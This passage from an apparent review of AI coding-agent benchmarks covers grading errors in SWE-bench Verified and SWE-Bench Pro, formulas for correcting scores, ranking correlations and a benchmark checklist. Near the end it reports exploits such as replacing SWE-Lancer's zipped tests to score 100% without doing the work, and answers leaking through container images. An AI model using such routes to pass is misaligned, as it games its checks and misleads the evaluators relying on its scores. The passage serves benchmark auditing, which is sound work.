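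Replacing tasks also changed the mix of subjects in CORE-Bench. Computer science fell from 40% of the tasks to 33%, while medical science rose from 29% to 41%. An agent's old and new scores could therefore differ partly because it is better at some subjects than others.

One round of repair may not be enough. Nadgir and colleagues also built a set of tasks from other fields, starting with 30. They removed 12, edited 8 and added 6, then removed another 5 after finding more errors in the logs of later runs. Many of the fixes in Terminal-Bench 2.1 came from users' reports, according to its release note (Terminal-Bench, 2026), so maintainers need a public place to collect such reports.

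Tasks can also break after release. Buchanan and colleagues found that changes to outside software, websites or other resources caused problems in 12 of the 28 defective Terminal-Bench tasks. SWE-Bench Pro V2 is less exposed because its tasks run from saved images, but 32 tasks still download something. Rerunning every reference patch before each release would catch downloads that have stopped working.

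## Recomputing the scores and reporting them

An auditor who has checked samples of passing and failing runs can estimate what an agent would have scored with correct grades. Let p be the reported resolve rate, a the share of passing runs that are false passes, and b the share of failing runs that are false failures. The corrected rate is

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

The first term covers the correct patches that passed, and the second adds the correct patches that failed. This is the earlier formula, R = C − F + P, solved for C, the share of correct patches.

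TestJack provides p and a for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 80.5% of its runs, and the audit refuted 7.6% of those passes. If none of the failures were false, the corrected rate is

80.5 × (1 − 0.076) + 19.5 × 0 = 74.4%.

Yao and colleagues publish this figure as the corrected rate. But they audited only passing runs, so setting b to zero is an assumption. If b were instead 30%, a value chosen only for illustration, the second term would add almost 6 points and the corrected rate would be about 80%, nearly the same as the reported one. If b were above 31%, the reported score would be too low.

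The evidence about b is limited and mixed. OpenAI's engineers found 82 defective tasks in this benchmark, most of which have tests that require something the description doesn't specify. But METR's maintainers found a valid patch for only one of the 27 tasks whose failed patches they read. A b of 1 in 27 would put the corrected rate at 75.1%. Neither study looked at GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone could estimate b directly by reading a random sample of that model's 195 failed runs.

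Both a and b are shares of grades, and it is easy to confuse them with shares of correct and wrong patches. Datacurve reported the latter when it found that SWE-Bench Pro's tests reject 24% of correct patches and accept 8.5% of wrong ones. In the earlier example, an agent that writes correct patches for 80% of the tasks scores 62.5% under those tests. Its false passes are 1.7 points out of 62.5, so a is about 3%. Its false failures are 19.2 points out of 37.5, so b is about 51%. Putting 8.5% and 24% into the formula by mistake would give a corrected rate of 66%, not 80%. With f for the share of correct patches rejected and g for the share of wrong patches accepted, the right formula is

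(p − g) / (1 − f − g).

The values of a and b also depend on the agent. If an agent never writes a wrong patch, a is 0 and every failure is false, even if the tests are good. So an auditor can't use rates from a study of a different agent.

### Errors that cancel in the total

Using the same a and b for every agent shrinks the gaps between their scores but can't change their order. The corrected rate can also be written as b + (1 − a − b)p, which rises with p as long as a and b add up to less than 1. With a at 7.6% and b at 30%, a 5-point lead becomes 3.1 points.

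Rankings go wrong when agents have different error rates. Here is an invented example:

| | Reported | False passes | False failures | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 78% | 10 points | 4 points | 72% |
| Agent B | 74% | 4 points | 10 points | 80% |

The errors cancel out in the two agents' average, which is 76% both before and after the correction, but the uncorrected scores put the wrong agent ahead. This could happen if Agent A remembers the names that overly strict tests require and fixes only the case in the bug report, while Agent B writes more general fixes and chooses its own names.

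Stronger tests can also lower real agents' scores by different amounts. In the SWE-ABS study, the agent Bloop solved 356 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and a June 2025 version of the agent Warp solved 355. With the strengthened tests, Bloop solved 298 and Warp 263. The gap between them grew from one task to 35, although some of the rejected patches may have been correct.

### Three corrections for SWE-bench Verified

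| Correction | Runs | Passes rejected | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost's tests | 30 agents from 2025 | 105 of 11,041 (1.0%) | 0.70 points |
| SWE-ABS | The same 30 agents | 2,184 of 11,041 (19.8%) | 14.56 points |
| TestJack | GPT-5.6 Sol, two runs per task | 61 of 805 (7.6%) | 6.1 points |

Each drop is the number of rejected passes divided by the total number of runs. None of the three methods checks for false failures. Adding the drops would be a mistake, because the methods may reject some patches for the same faults.

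UTBoost and SWE-ABS tested the same patches here, so the difference in their results comes entirely from their tests. Most of the 2025 agents had probably stopped making the mistakes that UTBoost's tests catch.

The gap between SWE-ABS and TestJack is harder to explain because they evaluated different agents. The 30 agents in SWE-ABS lost between 10.6 and 18.4 points, so even the least affected lost more than GPT-5.6 Sol did under TestJack. The agent software is probably not the reason, because the four agents that used mini-SWE-agent, as Yao and colleagues did, still lost 15.0 to 17.4 points. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer and may make fewer mistakes. It may also have memorized more of the published fixes.

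The two methods also have different standards of correctness. TestJack's reviewer agent discards tests that require more than the problem statement does, so it might well discard the numeric-password test that SWE-ABS used to reject 25 Django patches.

However, neither method is always stricter. Yao and colleagues also ran both on the same 2,931 passing runs from DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon. SWE-ABS rejected 8.5% and TestJack's full audit refuted 43.2%, the reverse of their order on SWE-bench Verified. One likely reason is that many tasks in these three benchmarks are much larger. An auditor reading a long patch has many requirements to check, and tests written in advance may cover only a few of them.

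Chance adds much less uncertainty than the choice of method. The Wilson interval for 61 refutations in 805 passes is 5.9% to 9.6%, which would put GPT-5.6 Sol's corrected rate between 72.8% and 75.7% if b is zero. The true interval is somewhat wider because two runs at the same task tend to fail in the same way.

Running the SWE-ABS tests on GPT-5.6 Sol's 805 passing patches would show how much of the gap comes from the agents. Yu and colleagues have published the tests, so anyone with the patches could easily do this. If the tests rejected about 20% of the patches, the gap would come mainly from the methods. A rate near 8% would suggest that the newer model makes fewer of the mistakes SWE-ABS can catch.

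### How much the ranking changed

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. If agent i moves by dᵢ places and there are n agents, the coefficient is

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when the two rankings are the same, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It squares each change in rank, so large changes count much more than small ones.

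Yu and colleagues report a fall from 0.98 with UTBoost's tests to 0.82 with SWE-ABS. This is not a decline over time. Each number compares the original ranking with the ranking under one set of added tests. An appendix gives 0.79 for SWE-ABS, but the published ranks support the higher figure. The 30 agents moved by an average of four places, and the squares of their moves add up to 752, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 752) / (30 × 899) ≈ 0.83.

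The small remaining difference from 0.82 may come from the way the calculation handles tied scores.

The number of agents that changed rank is less informative. UTBoost's tests changed the rank of 24 of the 30 agents, but most of the moves were small, so the correlation was still 0.98.

The correlation also depends on how close together the scores are. Yu and colleagues tested 29 models in one simple agent. Most of the stronger models lost 12 to 19 points, much like the 30 leading agents, but no model moved more than three places, and the published ranks give a correlation of 0.99. These models' original scores ranged from 8.0% to 74.4%, while only 8.4 points separated the 30 leading agents. The leading agents' lower correlation of 0.82 is therefore partly due to their close scores.

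With scores that close together, rerunning the agents on the original tests would also change their order, because scores from single runs on this benchmark vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points, according to the analysis cited earlier. A fair test of whether SWE-ABS reorders agents more than chance does would compare its correlation of 0.82 with the correlation between two sets of runs graded by the original tests.

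Jarmak recommends comparing results task by task when choosing between two systems. Dan and colleagues did this for the model GLM-5.3 in two scaffolds (the software that turns a model into an agent), mini-swe-agent and Pi. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, the model solved 15 tasks only with mini-swe-agent and 21 only with Pi. The results were the same on the other 606 tasks. Pi's lead is 6 tasks out of 642, or 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 2.8. Because the interval includes zero, these results don't show that Pi is better, even though it would rank higher on a leaderboard.

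### Passing SWE-Bench Pro and passing an audit

Two results from October 2026 seem to conflict. Yao and colleagues refuted 29.2% of one model's passes on SWE-Bench Pro, while Dan and colleagues reported that an agent solved 99.4% of the repaired version.

The first number is the share of passing patches that failed a further check. GPT-5.6 Sol, at medium reasoning effort in mini-swe-agent, passed 51.4% of its runs on the original 731 tasks, and the audit lowered this to 36.4%. The second number is the share of the 642 V2 tasks on which a patch from Claude Opus 5, at a very high effort setting in Claude Code, passed the hidden tests. Nobody ran TestJack on those patches, so both results could be accurate.

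GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 51.4% to 95.5% on V2, but the V2 run used a higher effort setting and a different scaffold, Codex. Removing 89 tasks can't account for much of that rise. Even if the model had failed all 89, dropping them would have raised its score only to 58.5%. The other 37 points must come from the repairs, the higher effort and the new scaffold, in unknown proportions.

The repairs mostly dealt with false failures, and Yao and colleagues' results imply that V2 still has some weak tests. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each task twice, so its 219 refuted passes come from at least 110 tasks. Only 89 tasks were dropped, so even if all 89 were among those 110, the tests for at least 21 tasks still in V2 had accepted a patch that TestJack refuted. Some of those refutations may be mistaken.

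The share of Claude Opus 5's passes that are wrong may be lower than 29.2%, because it is a stronger system and the clearer V2 instructions may have helped it meet requirements that the tests don't check. Dan and colleagues describe V2 as correctly graded, but their evidence that it accepts correct patches is stronger than their evidence that it rejects wrong ones.

Comparing the two results properly would require auditing the V2 passes. Auditing Claude Opus 5's 638 passes would cost less than $6,000 at about $9 each, the approximate cost of TestJack's full audit on other benchmarks. Auditing GPT-5.6 Sol on V2 with its original scaffold and effort setting would also help, because the model would then be the same in both studies. In either case, engineers should check a sample of the verdicts.

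### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

In July 2025 Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of yes-or-no questions for people who build or use benchmarks for AI agents. They drew it up from their own experience, earlier reports of faults, and 17 benchmarks that major AI companies used or that had won academic awards. It has three parts:

- Task validity has ten items. They ask, for example, whether the agent is kept away from the answers, whether each task is solvable, and whether the environment stays the same over time.
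- Outcome validity depends on how the benchmark grades. For unit tests, the items ask whether someone has verified the tests and whether the developers measured their quality with something like code coverage. Other items apply to text matching, language-model judges and checks on the final state of a system.
- Reporting has 13 items, including statistical uncertainty, the estimated effect of known flaws, and results for human experts and for an agent that does nothing.

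Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Some of the faults were large:

- In the airline section of τ-bench, which simulates customer service, an agent that does nothing scores 38%. Some requests are impossible by design, and the benchmark counts them as handled correctly if the database doesn't change. An agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35%.
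- SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, keeps its tests in a password-protected ZIP file. An agent can replace the files inside without the password, so it can score 100% without doing any of the work.
- KernelBench tests programs for graphics chips on random numbers but never varies the shape or memory layout of the data. This overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.
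- OSWorld, which tests whether agents can use a computer, relied on live websites. Changes to those sites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section and lowered one agent's score there by 28 points.

They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, their own benchmark of attacks on websites. One of the benchmark's tests looked for a SLEEP command in the database log, but the command could appear there without having run. Fixing this and other faults reduced the overestimate of agents' scores by 33 points.

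The checklist's reliability depends on the person who fills it in. SWE-bench Verified got all ten points for task validity, including one for keeping the answers out of the agent's reach, but users reported in 2025 that SWE-bench's images contained later commits with the fixes. SWE-bench Verified got only 4 of 13 points for reporting, with none for measuring the effect of its flaws or for giving margins of error.

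As an example of good reporting, Zhu and colleagues revised the leaderboard of BIRD, a benchmark in which agents turn questions into database queries. About 11.65% of its reference queries were wrong, so they applied the correction formula with both a and b set to 11.65%. The top system's score fell from 74.9% to about 69%, with an interval of 66.8% to 71.4%. That interval overlaps those of the next 12 systems, so they list the top system's possible rank as 1 to 13.

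Their correction works less well for the lowest-scoring models. It raises the score of T5-Base, a small model, from 6.3% to about 16.5%. For that to be right, 11.65% of the model's answers that were marked wrong would have to be correct, although it passed only 6.3% of all the questions. A wrong reference query can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, but this seldom happens to a weak model because it gives few correct answers. Zhu and colleagues would have needed separate estimates of a and b for each system, or at least for weak and strong ones.

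### What a score report should state

- The benchmark version, including the exact commits of the tasks and the harness. Yao and colleagues list both for SWE-Bench Pro.
- The model, effort setting, scaffold, time limit and number of attempts. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, the model Inkling scored 84.1% in Pi and 91.6% in a scaffold called OpenCode.
- The network rules while the agent works and during grading, and whether the agent could see the project's later history or use web tools outside the container.
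- An interval, with a note on what it covers. Claude Opus 5's 99.4% has an interval of 98.4% to 99.8%, which does not allow for wrong grades.
- The known defects, any tasks left out, and estimates of a and b with the number of runs behind each. If nobody has measured one of these rates, the report should say so.
- The patches, the grade for each task and the logs, so that others can regrade the work when someone finds a new defect. Dan and colleagues released all 5,778 logs from their comparison of scaffolds.
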